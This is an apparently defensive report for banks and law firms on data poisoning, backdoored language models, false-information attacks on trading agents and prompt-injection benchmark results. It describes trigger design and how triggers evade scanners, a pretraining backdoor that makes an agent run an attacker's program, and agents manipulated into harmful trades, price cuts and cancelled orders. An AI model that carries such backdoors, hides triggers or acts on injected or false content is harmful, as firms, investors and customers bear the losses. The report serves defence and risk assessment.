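The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service to switch from English to German when it saw the trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80 percent, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The number needed did depend on the learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the model. With the smallest dataset, a higher rate cut the number from 90 to 20.

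A spot check would often miss a small number of poisoned records, and staff would still have to recognise any they did read. If 90 of a firm's 100,000 training records are poisoned and staff read a random 1 percent of the 100,000, the chance that they see none of the poisoned ones is 0.99^90, or about 40 percent.

### Larger models, harmful actions and later training

The 250-document result has three main limits. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have. Producing gibberish is also much simpler than finding a client's file and sending it to a stranger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise says the result makes such attacks more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to leak data. Finally, Souly and colleagues did not put their pretrained models through realistic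 safety training.

In a smaller test, the researchers fine-tuned models that had the German backdoor on examples that answered German questions in English. About 100 examples cut the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 percent, and similar training brought it almost to zero on a smaller open model. But those examples directly corrected the planted behaviour, and a firm cannot write such examples unless it knows what the backdoor does.

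In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues reported that a backdoor planted during pretraining survived later training on instructions, safety and tool use, which contained no poison. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then turned each into an agent that types commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent could issue a command that would download and run an attacker's program.

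The more effective trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a particular company's name. With 0.1 percent of the pretraining text poisoned, the final success rates were 13.1 percent for the smallest model, 51.9 percent for the middle one and 92.7 percent for the largest. A test prompt counted as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries, so the rate for a single try is lower. All three models were trained on the same amount of text, so the larger ones were more vulnerable to the same amount of poisoned text. The other trigger, a rare string of symbols, worked on only 10.5 percent of prompts with the largest model.

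The dose was also far larger than 250 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut it to 2,500, the rare trigger worked on 1.4 percent of prompts, again with 32 tries each and in a single training run. The effect was much weaker than the gibberish reliably produced with a tenth as many documents. Harmful actions may therefore need much more poison than simple behaviour, but the researchers did not test the more effective trigger at this dose. Their largest model was also smaller than the 13-billion-parameter one, and neither study establishes what would happen in a leading model.

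Some poisoning fades with further training. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) taught models to prefer one brand to another, such as Boeing to Airbus. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the strongest dose raised the preference for the favoured brand by 19 percentage points after pretraining, but only 2.6 points remained after ordinary instruction training. The larger models generally kept less of the effect than the smaller ones. This preference may have faded more than the backdoor because ordinary training includes many everyday questions, which can dilute a general preference, but does not include the trigger. The two studies also used different models and training data, so this explanation is untested.

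Graf and colleagues also estimated how easily an outsider could get text into pretraining data through comments on web pages. They found comments on 3.4 percent of the pages they examined. In simulations, 71.9 percent of planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 percent of those passed the later filters. Together, these rates imply that about 0.13 percent of attempts would succeed, so getting 250 poisoned pages into the data would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages. The researchers consider this feasible with automated posting, but they posted nothing on real sites, and the companies that build leading models may filter differently.

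### Evidence from finance and law

Experiments on language models fine-tuned for finance or law are scarce. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes a hypothetical attacker who puts misleading interpretations of cases into a legal model's training data. The closest evidence comes from general-purpose models that learned false financial news and from older kinds of financial software.

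In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested the false news attack, in which the attacker is an ordinary user who can only write prompts and rate the answers. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 rated answers, a tenth of them poisoned to favour false headlines, such as one about a stock market fall. When the model had to choose between a true and a false answer, it chose the false one 80.7 percent of the time, up from 34 percent before the attack. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 honest ones, it still chose the false answer 73 percent of the time. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

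The attack mostly failed when the model answered in its own words. The model kept giving its original answers even when 40 percent of 5,000 ratings were poisoned. In a preliminary run with half of 10,000 ratings poisoned, 16 percent of its answers were false. A lawyer who types an open question is probably safer from this attack than a bank whose agent must choose between "approve" and "reject".

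Zeng and colleagues review experiments on conventional financial models, which classify or forecast rather than write text. In one, reversing the labels on 5 percent of the training data reduced the share of fraudulent insurance claims a detector caught from 88 to 47 percent. In another, an attacker swapped the "buy" and "sell" labels on the 10 percent of a trading model's training examples where this would do the most damage, and losses rose by more than 130 percent. These attacks damaged the models' ordinary performance, so a test on trustworthy data would have exposed them.

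Damage can also build up slowly in a model that a firm retrains regularly. Zeng and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial data in which an attacker added a few malicious examples before each retraining. The model's error rate was 0.73 percent after ten rounds but reached 30 percent after fifteen. A bank that compared each new model only with the previous one might accept every small change.

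Poisoned fine-tuning data can also expose other people's records. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, added 50 poisoned examples to about 5,000 honest ones from other contributors. After fine-tuning one model on them, they could make it reproduce 8.84 percent of the other contributors' questions almost word for word, compared with 2.38 percent without the poison. The data were mathematics problems, but if a law firm trained a shared model on several clients' questions, one client might be able to extract another's in the same way.

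### Why ordinary tests miss a trigger

An ordinary test checks a model's answers to a set of tasks, so a model with a backdoor can do as well as a clean one if no task contains the trigger. In Hu and colleagues' study, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 percent on general tests, compared with 58.3 percent for the unpoisoned model. These poisoned models never issued the malicious command in the standard test of command-line tasks.

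If the trigger is an arbitrary phrase, testers have almost no chance of guessing it. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^15 possible three-token sequences, so a million tests, each with a different sequence, would have a one-in-a-billion chance of including the trigger.

A trigger made of ordinary words is more likely to appear by accident but harder to screen out. If a supplier's name were the trigger, a company could not block every invoice that contained it. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026), which studied models that handle both text and images, found that prompt scanners built to detect injected commands almost never flagged common trigger words. A scanner that looks for gibberish caught 4 to 6 percent. A trigger can also be a topic or a tone, with no fixed wording. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a shift in research towards such triggers, which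 blend in with legitimate requests.

Researchers have tried to find triggers by examining the trained model. One scanner samples random outputs from a suspect model in the hope that some will repeat poisoned training data it has memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that idea on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 random outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have triggered it.

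*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that looks for the trigger in a model's parameters without running the model. It found part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, but both models in that test were even smaller than the 600-million-parameter model in the 250-document study. An attacker who knows the method can train a model so that the trigger no longer comes first in the method's overall ranking. The method also needs the model's files, which a firm does not have when it uses the model through an online service.

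A firm should repeat its tests after fine-tuning a downloaded model. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning itself triggered a model's misbehavior. Such a model could pass every test on arrival and misbehave only after being trained on the firm's records.

### Checks a bank or law firm can make

The first decision is whether to fine-tune at all. If an agent needs facts from past contracts, the firm can usually keep them in a document store, where staff can correct or delete them. Fine-tuning makes more sense for teaching a fixed task, such as sorting invoices by type.

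**The firm should record where its training data came from.** For each training example, it should keep the author, the source, any later changes and the model versions trained on it. If staff later discover that a supplier sent hostile invoices, they can find every model trained on them. The record also lets the firm limit how many examples any one outsider contributes. Limiting the number is more useful than limiting the percentage, but no experiment has established a safe number, and an attacker may get around the limit by using several names.

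**Leaving outsiders' text out of the training data protects a model better than filtering that text.** The best filter that Furukawa and Oprea tried had an F1 score of 0.378. F1 combines the share of poisoned examples caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and a perfect filter would score 1. To train a model to sort invoices, a company could use the supplier's category from its own register and leave out the free-text notes. It should also leave out user ratings until someone has checked them. The company loses some useful examples this way, and dishonest staff can still falsify the internal records.

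A firm can compare its fine-tuned model with a clean baseline, which is a second copy of the same starting model fine-tuned on a smaller set of records that staff have checked. The firm runs both models on a month of real documents and examines the cases where they disagree. If one supplier accounts for most of the disagreements, the supplier's name or the wording of its documents may be a trigger. Keeping the baseline fixed across retrainings lets slow changes add up to a visible difference. The comparison cannot reveal a trigger that does not appear in that month's documents, or a backdoor from pretraining, which both models would have.

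**A firm can ask its supplier for specific guarantees.** A contract can require the supplier to disclose its main data sources, keep the firm's text and ratings out of training, give notice before changing the model, and report any poisoning it discovers. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers strip out comments or treat pages with open comment forms as riskier, and a firm can ask whether its supplier does so. A promise that a model contains no backdoor is less useful because the supplier can't reliably know this, though it may still help the firm recover its losses.

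The firm should check the digital signature on a downloaded model file to confirm that the file came from the named supplier and that nobody has changed it since the supplier signed it. Adapters need the same check. But if the supplier unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data, the poisoned model will still have a valid signature.

None of these checks can rule out a backdoor, so the limits on the agent's actions must work even if the model has one. Hu and colleagues recommend checking actions before they run, because a backdoored agent must eventually issue a command, whatever its trigger. A payment system that accepts only accounts from a read-only supplier register would stop a backdoored model from paying a fraudster's account, but not from approving a genuine supplier's inflated invoices.

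## Handling false information that contains no instruction

An agent can approve an inflated invoice without a backdoor or an injected command if it sees nothing to show that the amount is false. In a false-information attack, the agent follows its operator's instructions correctly and still does what the attacker wants. The best evidence comes from trading agents. In one set of simulations, false information changed an agent's decision in 62 percent of runs, and injected commands did so in 14 percent. Other studies found lower rates for false news, and one found no significant difference between the two kinds of attack. An operator can reduce the danger by checking important claims outside the model and limiting how much the agent can risk on one report, but most such measures slow the agent down.

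### Why defences against commands do not apply

Suppose an investor tells an agent to sell a company's shares if serious bad news appears, and a fraudster posts a false report of the chief executive's arrest. The agent reads the post and sells. A guard that looks for commands finds none, and separating instructions from data does not prevent the sale, because the investor wants the agent to treat the post as data. Having the agent plan before it reads the post does not help either, because selling on bad news is already part of the plan.

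Wang and Saxena (2026) argue in *Fake News, Real Crashes* that a filter cannot identify false information from the wording of a single report. A true report of an arrest could use the same words as a false one, so a filter strict enough to block the false report would also block the true one. Telling them apart requires information from outside the text, such as a reliable record of who published it, a second source or market data. Rules about data origin, like those in CaMeL and FIDES, can help, but someone must first decide which sources the agent may trade on.

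An invented event is a simpler deception than a contract's claim about what it covers or a one-sided selection of true passages, because a single fact check can expose it.

### The 2013 hoax and today's trading agents

False news moved markets long before language models could trade. Wang and Saxena recount that on 23 April 2013, a group called the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. Within three minutes, the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost an estimated $136 billion. An agent that reads social media may act on a post from anyone, so an attacker might not need to break into an account that traders trust, as this group did.

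Trading agents are now a consumer product. In May 2026, the US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect their own agents, which could trade without the customer approving each transaction (InvestmentNews, *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading*). When Robinhood (2026) announced agents built into its own app, it reported that more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents by 29 September. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, expects about 29 million customers to have access to the built-in agents. eToro, Public and Coinbase also let customers connect outside agents, as does Interactive Brokers, according to Wang and Saxena.

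Roberts writes that agents transact on Robinhood nearly 30 million times a day. But Robinhood's own figure is a count of tool uses, and many of those uses may only be price lookups.

Robinhood's built-in agent can spend only the money in a separate account. By default, customers must approve each trade, but they can turn this requirement off. They can also limit how much the agent trades at a time. The company plans a feature that will run a strategy overnight. One of the data services Robinhood offers tracks stories about stocks as they spread on social media, where anyone can post. None of the studies described here tested attacks on these products.

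### 62 percent against 14 percent

Wang and Saxena built a simple trading agent, 130 lines of code around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. For each decision, the agent received a stock's prices and technical indicators, its own current position and some news, and chose to buy, sell or hold. The researchers recorded its decision on ordinary news as a baseline, then added one hostile item and ran the agent again. They collected about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks, all in simulation with historical prices.

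An attack counted as successful if the agent's action or the number of shares differed from the baseline. False information succeeded in 62 percent of 3,750 runs, and injected commands succeeded in 14 percent of 3,000. The agent repeated its baseline decision in all 150 reruns without an attack, so random variation does not explain the changes.

This definition includes changes that the attacker may not have wanted. In a separate test of 990 runs, which used false reports of events such as takeovers and regulatory decisions, the agent's decision changed in 543 runs (55 percent). In 474 of those 543 runs, or 48 percent of all runs, the agent made the trade the attacker intended.

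Surface signs of credibility mattered more than the claim itself. One false report that had succeeded in every run failed in every run after the researchers removed some of those signs without changing the claim. They tested each wording only five times, on a single stock. A firm cannot use these signs to filter out false reports, because genuine breaking news has them too.

The 14 percent rate probably understates what injected commands can do. A quarter of the commands tried to misuse tools, which the agent did not have, so they could not work as intended. Without them, the rate is 16 percent. The researchers also did not adapt the commands to the agent, and in most tests they put the hostile item under a label marking it as adversarial. In a test of false reports, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when the label was present, but it changed 46 percent of its decisions when the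 same reports appeared as ordinary headlines. Wang and Saxena do not report that comparison for injected commands.

The false information category arguably includes a command too, since one of its five types told the agent to decide on a few selected indicators alone. Without that type, the category's average would be 64 percent.

### A larger model, a debate and a combined report

Wang and Saxena replayed five attacks on larger models. GPT-4o changed 44 percent of its decisions, compared with 65 percent for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o ignored fake technical indicators, which conflicted with the real ones in its context, but acted on invented events 93 percent of the time.

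GPT-5 changed 45 percent of its decisions overall, and the researchers conclude that a reasoning model is no defence. Its rate was 43 percent on invented events, less than half of GPT-4o's, but 60 percent on fake indicators, where GPT-4o's was zero. These figures are imprecise because the test covered only five stocks, with three runs of each attack.

The researchers also divided the work among several agents and ran 200 attacks on each arrangement.

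| Arrangement | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| One agent | 75% |
| A news analyst, then a risk evaluator, then a trader | 28% |
| Three analysts debate, then a trader decides | 74% |
| One agent combines three analysts' reports for a trader | 9% |

In the debate, the analysts seemed to reach a consensus around the false story, and the trader acted on it. All the analysts had read the same news, so their agreement added no evidence. With a combined report instead of a debate, the false story still appeared in at least one agent's output in every run, but the trader received a hedged summary and usually did nothing.

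The arrangement behind the 9 percent result may also miss genuine news. Its analysts had no outside source for checking the false report, so it probably works by discounting sudden news in general, whether true or false. Wang and Saxena compared its ordinary trading with the single agent's and found that both traded one stock in eight, which is too few trades to show how much genuine news it would miss.

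### Lower rates in other studies

*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attacked a team of agents modelled on a trading firm. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) made small misleading changes to genuine news given to an agent that traded Bitcoin. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) replaced news and social media posts about selected stocks and measured how much money the agents made.

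| Study | False material | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | One item added to a stock's news | Any change of action or share count | 62% of runs |
| Na and colleagues | A tenth of the news articles | A change to the attacker's chosen trade | 19% when the goal was to buy, 22% when it was to sell |
| Liu and colleagues | Altered news, every day for 60 days | Any change of decision | 27% of decisions |
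| Yan and colleagues | News and posts about selected stocks | None, as the study measured returns | One-month return of 5.26%, against 11.59% with genuine news |

The definitions explain part of the gap, since Na and colleagues counted only changes to the trade the attacker wanted. The design of the agent probably matters more. When a single GPT-4.1 agent did the whole job in their tests, attacks meant to make it buy succeeded 70 percent of the time, close to Wang and Saxena's 75 percent for one agent. The 70 percent figure combines three attacks, one of which altered the agent's own objective. Dividing the work among several agents lowered the rate to between 29 and 48 percent. The 62 percent therefore describes a simple agent that decides in one step, and more elaborate systems may do better.

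Na and colleagues also put commands into social media posts. The commands succeeded 24 to 30 percent of the time. This was slightly more often than false news, though the difference was not statistically significant, so false news is not always the stronger attack.

Voting among agents gave uneven protection in the tests. When three analysts voted and one of them received false articles, the attack made the GPT-4.1 team sell in fewer than 1 percent of cases but buy in 44 percent. One of the other analysts often already favoured buying, so the misled analyst's vote created a majority.

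Liu and colleagues' attack changed 16 of 60 decisions, or 27 percent. Part of it altered the agent's own prompt, which someone who can only publish news could not do. Without that part, the attack changed 14 decisions.

In Yan and colleagues' test, an agent that chose its own tools earned 7.81 percent in a month without added news and 11.59 percent with genuine news. With false news it earned 5.26 percent, less than with no added news. The researchers consider an agent with a fixed sequence of steps more resistant because it earned 5.83 percent despite the false news. But the comparison doesn't include a run of that agent with genuine news, so it doesn't show how much the attack reduced its return.

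An attack success rate is a poor estimate of financial loss because a changed decision often costs nothing. Na and colleagues estimated how changing a single day's decision would affect a $100,000 portfolio, and the median successful false-news attack left the portfolio's final value unchanged. Liu and colleagues' agent gained 22.27 percent under attack and 23.50 percent without it.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which altering one day's headlines cut annual returns by 3.67 percentage points on average and by up to 17.70. The attack relied on look-alike letters and hidden text, which screening can sometimes find.

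The models in the main tests have since been replaced by newer ones. Robinhood's agents use GPT-6 models or Claude Opus 4.8, according to Roberts, and none of these studies reports results for those models. A stronger model with a search tool might look for confirmation before trading, but an operator should test that before relying on it.

### Checks, limits and their cost in speed

In their earlier review of 15 academic trading systems, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), Wang and Saxena found none that both verified where news came from and cross-checked it against other outlets. An operator can add both checks outside the model.

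The agent can limit its trading to information from verified sources, such as a news agency's authenticated feed or a regulator's database of company filings. Software must verify these sources. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) planted false articles in a news collection that small language models used to forecast events. Of the forecasts that could change, 56 percent crossed the 50 percent mark when one false article was added, compared with 12 percent when the researchers only reran the forecasts. The effect was the same whether the articles carried the name of a major news agency or an obscure site. A list of approved publishers stopped articles from obscure sites until the researchers put approved names on them.

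The drawback of this measure is that the agent must wait for an official source. If the chief executive's arrest is real, the company's filing may appear long after the first report, when the share price has already fallen. Verification can also fail when false information comes from a genuine source, as in the 2013 hoax, which was posted from the Associated Press's real account.

Checking a second outlet would probably have exposed that hoax, but the outlet must have done its own reporting, since an attacker can post one lie under several names. In Wang and Saxena's tests, false claims of agreement among several sources succeeded 62 percent of the time. Lu and Zhang made a separate forecast from each article and took the median. This worked against one false article, but five false articles changed 52 percent of the forecasts. Checking also delays the trade until another newsroom confirms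 the story, which takes perhaps minutes for a major event and much longer for news about a small company.

Giving an agent more headlines does not replace confirming a report. Wang and Saxena surrounded a false report with up to 240 other headlines, and the attack still succeeded every time. None of the added headlines contradicted the false report, so the test does not show what effect a denial would have had.

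Comparing a report with market data takes little time. When Liu and colleagues gave their agent a summary of recent price history, the number of changed decisions out of 60 fell from 16 to 11. This check helps most against fake market figures and least against an invented event, which prices would not yet reflect. It also needs a trustworthy price feed. Yan and colleagues used a compromised tool to show an agent prices about 60 percent below the real ones, and the agent spent 78 percent of its cash on the apparent bargains.

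A fixed delay gives the company or the news outlet time to deny a false report. A ten-minute wait would have kept an agent from selling during the three-minute fall in 2013. Wang and Saxena estimate that the advantage of fresh news lasts from seconds to minutes, so a firm that profits by reacting first would lose most of it. An investor who holds shares for years would lose much less. None of these studies estimates the cost of waiting.

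**Position limits reduce the damage without delaying the first trade.** In Wang and Saxena's simulation, an account could spend $20,000, half of it borrowed, and each false report that made the agent buy led it to commit about $16,000. If the broker's software capped trades based on an unverified report at 5 percent of the $20,000, the agent would commit only $1,000. The attack would still count as a success in their statistics, because the decision would have changed. The limit should cover all of a day's trades in a stock, or an attacker could get around it with repeated reports. The limit would also make the agent take longer to build a full position on genuine news.

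A cautious trading policy can also help. In a test on five stocks, changing the agent's setting from aggressive to conservative cut the attack's success rate from 70 to 28 percent, but the rate was still 70 percent on the two stocks the agent had been about to buy.

A person should review unusual trades, such as a sudden reversal or an order above the limit. The reviewer needs the original report and the publisher's verified identity, because the agent's explanation may only repeat the falsehood. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* identifies just one system, NextFund, that logs the path from evidence to trade. Review may take minutes during the day, but an overnight trade may have to wait until morning.

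An operator can combine these measures to keep some of the speed. The agent could immediately trade up to its limit and place the rest of the order only after a second outlet or a reviewer confirms the report. The investor would give up part of the gain on true news and risk a small sum on false news.

### Forged exhibits in legal work

The closest legal equivalent is a forged exhibit, an invented or altered document that one side offers as evidence. Suppose a supplier changes the date on an email to make a late delivery look on time. An agent that builds a timeline from the file would include the false date alongside the true ones. None of the trading studies tested legal agents, so their success rates do not apply to them, but similar checks do.

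A lawyer can check some documents against a verified source by requesting a statement from the bank or an order from the court's own records. The email could be checked against another recipient's copy, but two copies supplied by the same opponent would not be independent. The agent should also attribute disputed facts, for example by writing that an email from the supplier gives 3 May as the delivery date. If it writes only that delivery took place on 3 May, the next person or agent to use the timeline may treat the date as settled.

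Waiting usually does less harm in a lawsuit than in a market. If the next deadline is weeks away, a firm can spend several days obtaining the other copy of the email. The same delay could be serious if the exhibit arrives the day before a hearing or the client needs an urgent order to freeze someone's assets. A forensic examination takes even longer, so it makes sense mainly for exhibits that could decide the case.

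A law firm can adopt a rule, similar to a position limit, that no single unverified document may justify settling a claim, conceding a fact or accusing someone of fraud. A lawyer should review the original document before taking any of these steps. The agent can list every conflict between the document and delivery records, invoices or witness statements, and leave the lawyer to decide which is true.

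## Choosing a model and testing the finished system

Some models follow hostile text far more often than others. In PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a November 2026 test of 22 models doing office work, attacks succeeded in 2.4 percent of cases against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and in 91.4 percent against xAI's Grok 4.5. A firm can reduce its risk by choosing a resistant model. But published rates were measured with other agents, tasks and attackers, and the same model can fail in 0.05 percent of attempts in one test and in a third of cases in another. A firm has to test the finished system on its own kind of work to learn how often its agent fails.

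### How developers train resistance

Developers can train a model to follow a ranking of sources by giving it conversations in which two sources conflict and rewarding it for obeying the higher-ranked one. OpenAI tests the result with conflicts among messages from the system, the product's developer and the user. An invoice is none of these, so a good score on that test is weak evidence of how a model will treat instructions in an invoice.

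*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's October figures, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 percent of direct injections and 97.13 percent of indirect ones. It therefore failed on about 2.87 percent of indirect injections, the kind that reaches an accounts department.

The other main method is to train a model against an automated attacker. Human testers find serious flaws but work too slowly to produce the number and variety of attacks that training needs. By December 2025, OpenAI was using an automated attacker to harden its browser agent (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025), and in July 2026 it presented a much stronger one (*GPT‑Red*, 2026).

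OpenAI trained GPT-Red alongside a group of defending models. In each practice scenario, GPT-Red controlled one item, such as an email or part of a file. It earned a reward when it caused a genuine failure, and the defenders earned one when they resisted the attack and finished the user's task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI then used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. The company keeps GPT-Red in-house.

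The defenders need to be rewarded for finishing the task because a model that refuses everything is secure but useless. OpenAI reports that the training left GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities unchanged and did not make it refuse legitimate requests.

In a replica of a public competition, GPT-Red found a successful attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human testers. It also attacked an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it made the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. A company that lets an agent set prices or place orders faces the same kind of risk.

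After the training, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the GPT-5.6 family, failed on only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection, it failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. But the 0.05 percent measures resistance to the attacker OpenAI used in training, although in scenarios held back from training. GPT-5.6 Sol improved little on its predecessor, GPT-5.5, in a test of indirect injection built by the security company Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8 percent against GPT-5.5, according to a comparison published by Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. These results can both be correct, because a model can become much more resistant to direct injection while barely improving against indirect injection.

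### What the system cards report

A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives unusually detailed figures for prompt injection.

The Gray Swan test grew out of a public competition. According to Gray Swan, 464 people attacked 13 models more than 272,000 times in three weeks, and 8,648 of the attacks succeeded. Participants kept breaking the models at a roughly constant rate until the end, so more effort kept producing more successes. Gray Swan, two government institutes and several developers then built the test, which has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked on more than one model.

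Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5 percent against the earlier Opus 4.8. The rate was 16.5 percent for Meta's Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some, so this difference did not favour Claude. But the test used a fixed set of attacks, and Anthropic warns that a model can do well against known attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones.

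Fixed tests also go out of date. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, drawn from 1.8 million attacks made in a competition. At the time, the benchmark's attacks had a success rate of almost 100 percent against the agents tested. By mid-2026, Anthropic had stopped reporting its results on the benchmark because nearly all recent Claude models had close to perfect scores.

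For its other tests, Anthropic used attackers who had refined their attacks by interacting with models. The table gives results for three models with extended reasoning. The "attempts" columns give the share of all attempts that succeeded, and the "scenarios" columns give the number of scenarios with at least one successful attempt.

| Setting and model | Attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios, no safeguards | Attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios, with safeguards |
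|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Coding: Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Coding: Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |
| Operating a computer: Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Operating a computer: Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
| Operating a computer: Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 4 of 14 | 0.46% | 3 of 14 |
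| Web browser: Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Web browser: Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Web browser: Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* explains that Opus 5's zero in the browser depends on a setting called auto mode, which adds one safeguard that checks incoming material for injected instructions and another that blocks dangerous actions. Opus 4.8 failed in 81 scenarios without auto mode and in only one with it, so much of Opus 5's result is due to the safeguards.

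Auto mode is part of Anthropic's own products, so a bank that builds an agent on the same model would have to provide similar safeguards itself. The company NeuralTrust makes this point about OpenAI's models, whose protections are increasingly in software around the model that OpenAI runs on its own servers. NeuralTrust sells security for AI agents, but the point holds for any protection outside the model.

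A measured attack success rate of zero also has a margin of error. If the true rate were 2.3 percent of scenarios, a test of 129 independent scenarios would still have a 5 percent chance of finding no successful attack.

Newer models have appeared since July. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced those two models on 9 November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. A newer model is not always more resistant. In FrontierBreach, Fable 5.2 and the older Opus 5 both failed in 10.0 percent of cases. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, and FrontierBreach supports this, with failure rates of 7.6 percent for Astra and 33.3 percent for Sol. Opus 5's rates do not carry over to Opus 5.5, or GPT-6 Astra's to GPT-6.2, so a buyer should ask for results on the exact version it plans to use.

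### One model, six results

Published results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much depends on the test.

| Test | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | Share of attempts that succeeded | 0.05% |
| OpenAI's test with connectors, which link a model to outside services | Resistance score, where 1 is perfect | 1.000 |
| OpenAI's test with function calls, which run a developer's own tools | Resistance score, where 1 is perfect | 0.910 |
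| Gray Swan, one attempt | Chance that the attempt succeeds | 3.1% |
| Gray Swan, 15 attempts | Chance of at least one success | 20.0% |
| FrontierBreach | Share of test cases in which the attack succeeded | 33.3% |

The first figure is more favorable than the last, but both are accurate. NeuralTrust, which reports the two resistance scores, considers the lower one more relevant because agents work through function calls. A payment agent that uses a company's own tools works this way.

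**A rate per attempt can hide a serious weakness in one task.** When Opus 5 operated a computer without safeguards, the attacker made 2,800 attempts, 200 in each of 14 scenarios. About 15 succeeded, a rate of 0.54 percent. All of them were in one scenario, where the rate was about 7.5 percent. A firm whose work resembles that scenario would greatly underestimate its risk if it relied on the average.

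Counting failures by attempt and by scenario can rank the same systems in opposite orders. In the browser test without safeguards, Claude Sonnet 5 failed in 0.93 percent of attempts with extended reasoning and 1.01 percent without it, but the failures with reasoning affected nine scenarios rather than seven. In coding, adding safeguards to Mythos 5 slightly lowered the share of attack attempts that succeeded but raised the number of affected scenarios from eight to eleven. These differences are small and may be due to chance.

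A buyer also learns little about either model by comparing one vendor's result with safeguards to another's without them. With auto mode, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 both had a failure rate of zero in the browser, but without it Mythos 5 failed eight times as often as Opus 5. In older figures from Anthropic, Opus 4.5's failure rate in a browser was 8.0 percent for the model alone and 1.4 percent with improved safeguards.

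Test results also depend on how the attacker prepared. In Anthropic's coding test, the attacker had practised on the same scenarios but against earlier models. Attacks developed against Opus 5 itself might have succeeded more often. The coding test used 200 attempts per scenario and the browser test used ten, so their scenario counts are not comparable, even though both appear in the same system card.

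### The chance of one success in 500 documents

Suppose each hostile document has a 0.1 percent chance of making an agent send money to the wrong account, and attackers send 500 of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance that every one fails is 0.999^500, or about 61 percent. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.001)^500 ≈ 39 percent

This counts hostile documents only. Harmless ones do not add to it, however many arrive.

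The published results can test the assumption that attempts are independent. The next table uses the success rate for one attempt to calculate what the formula predicts for several. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which reports a Gray Swan test with very strong attacks. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat and are for the model operating a computer without safeguards.

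| Model | Success in one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

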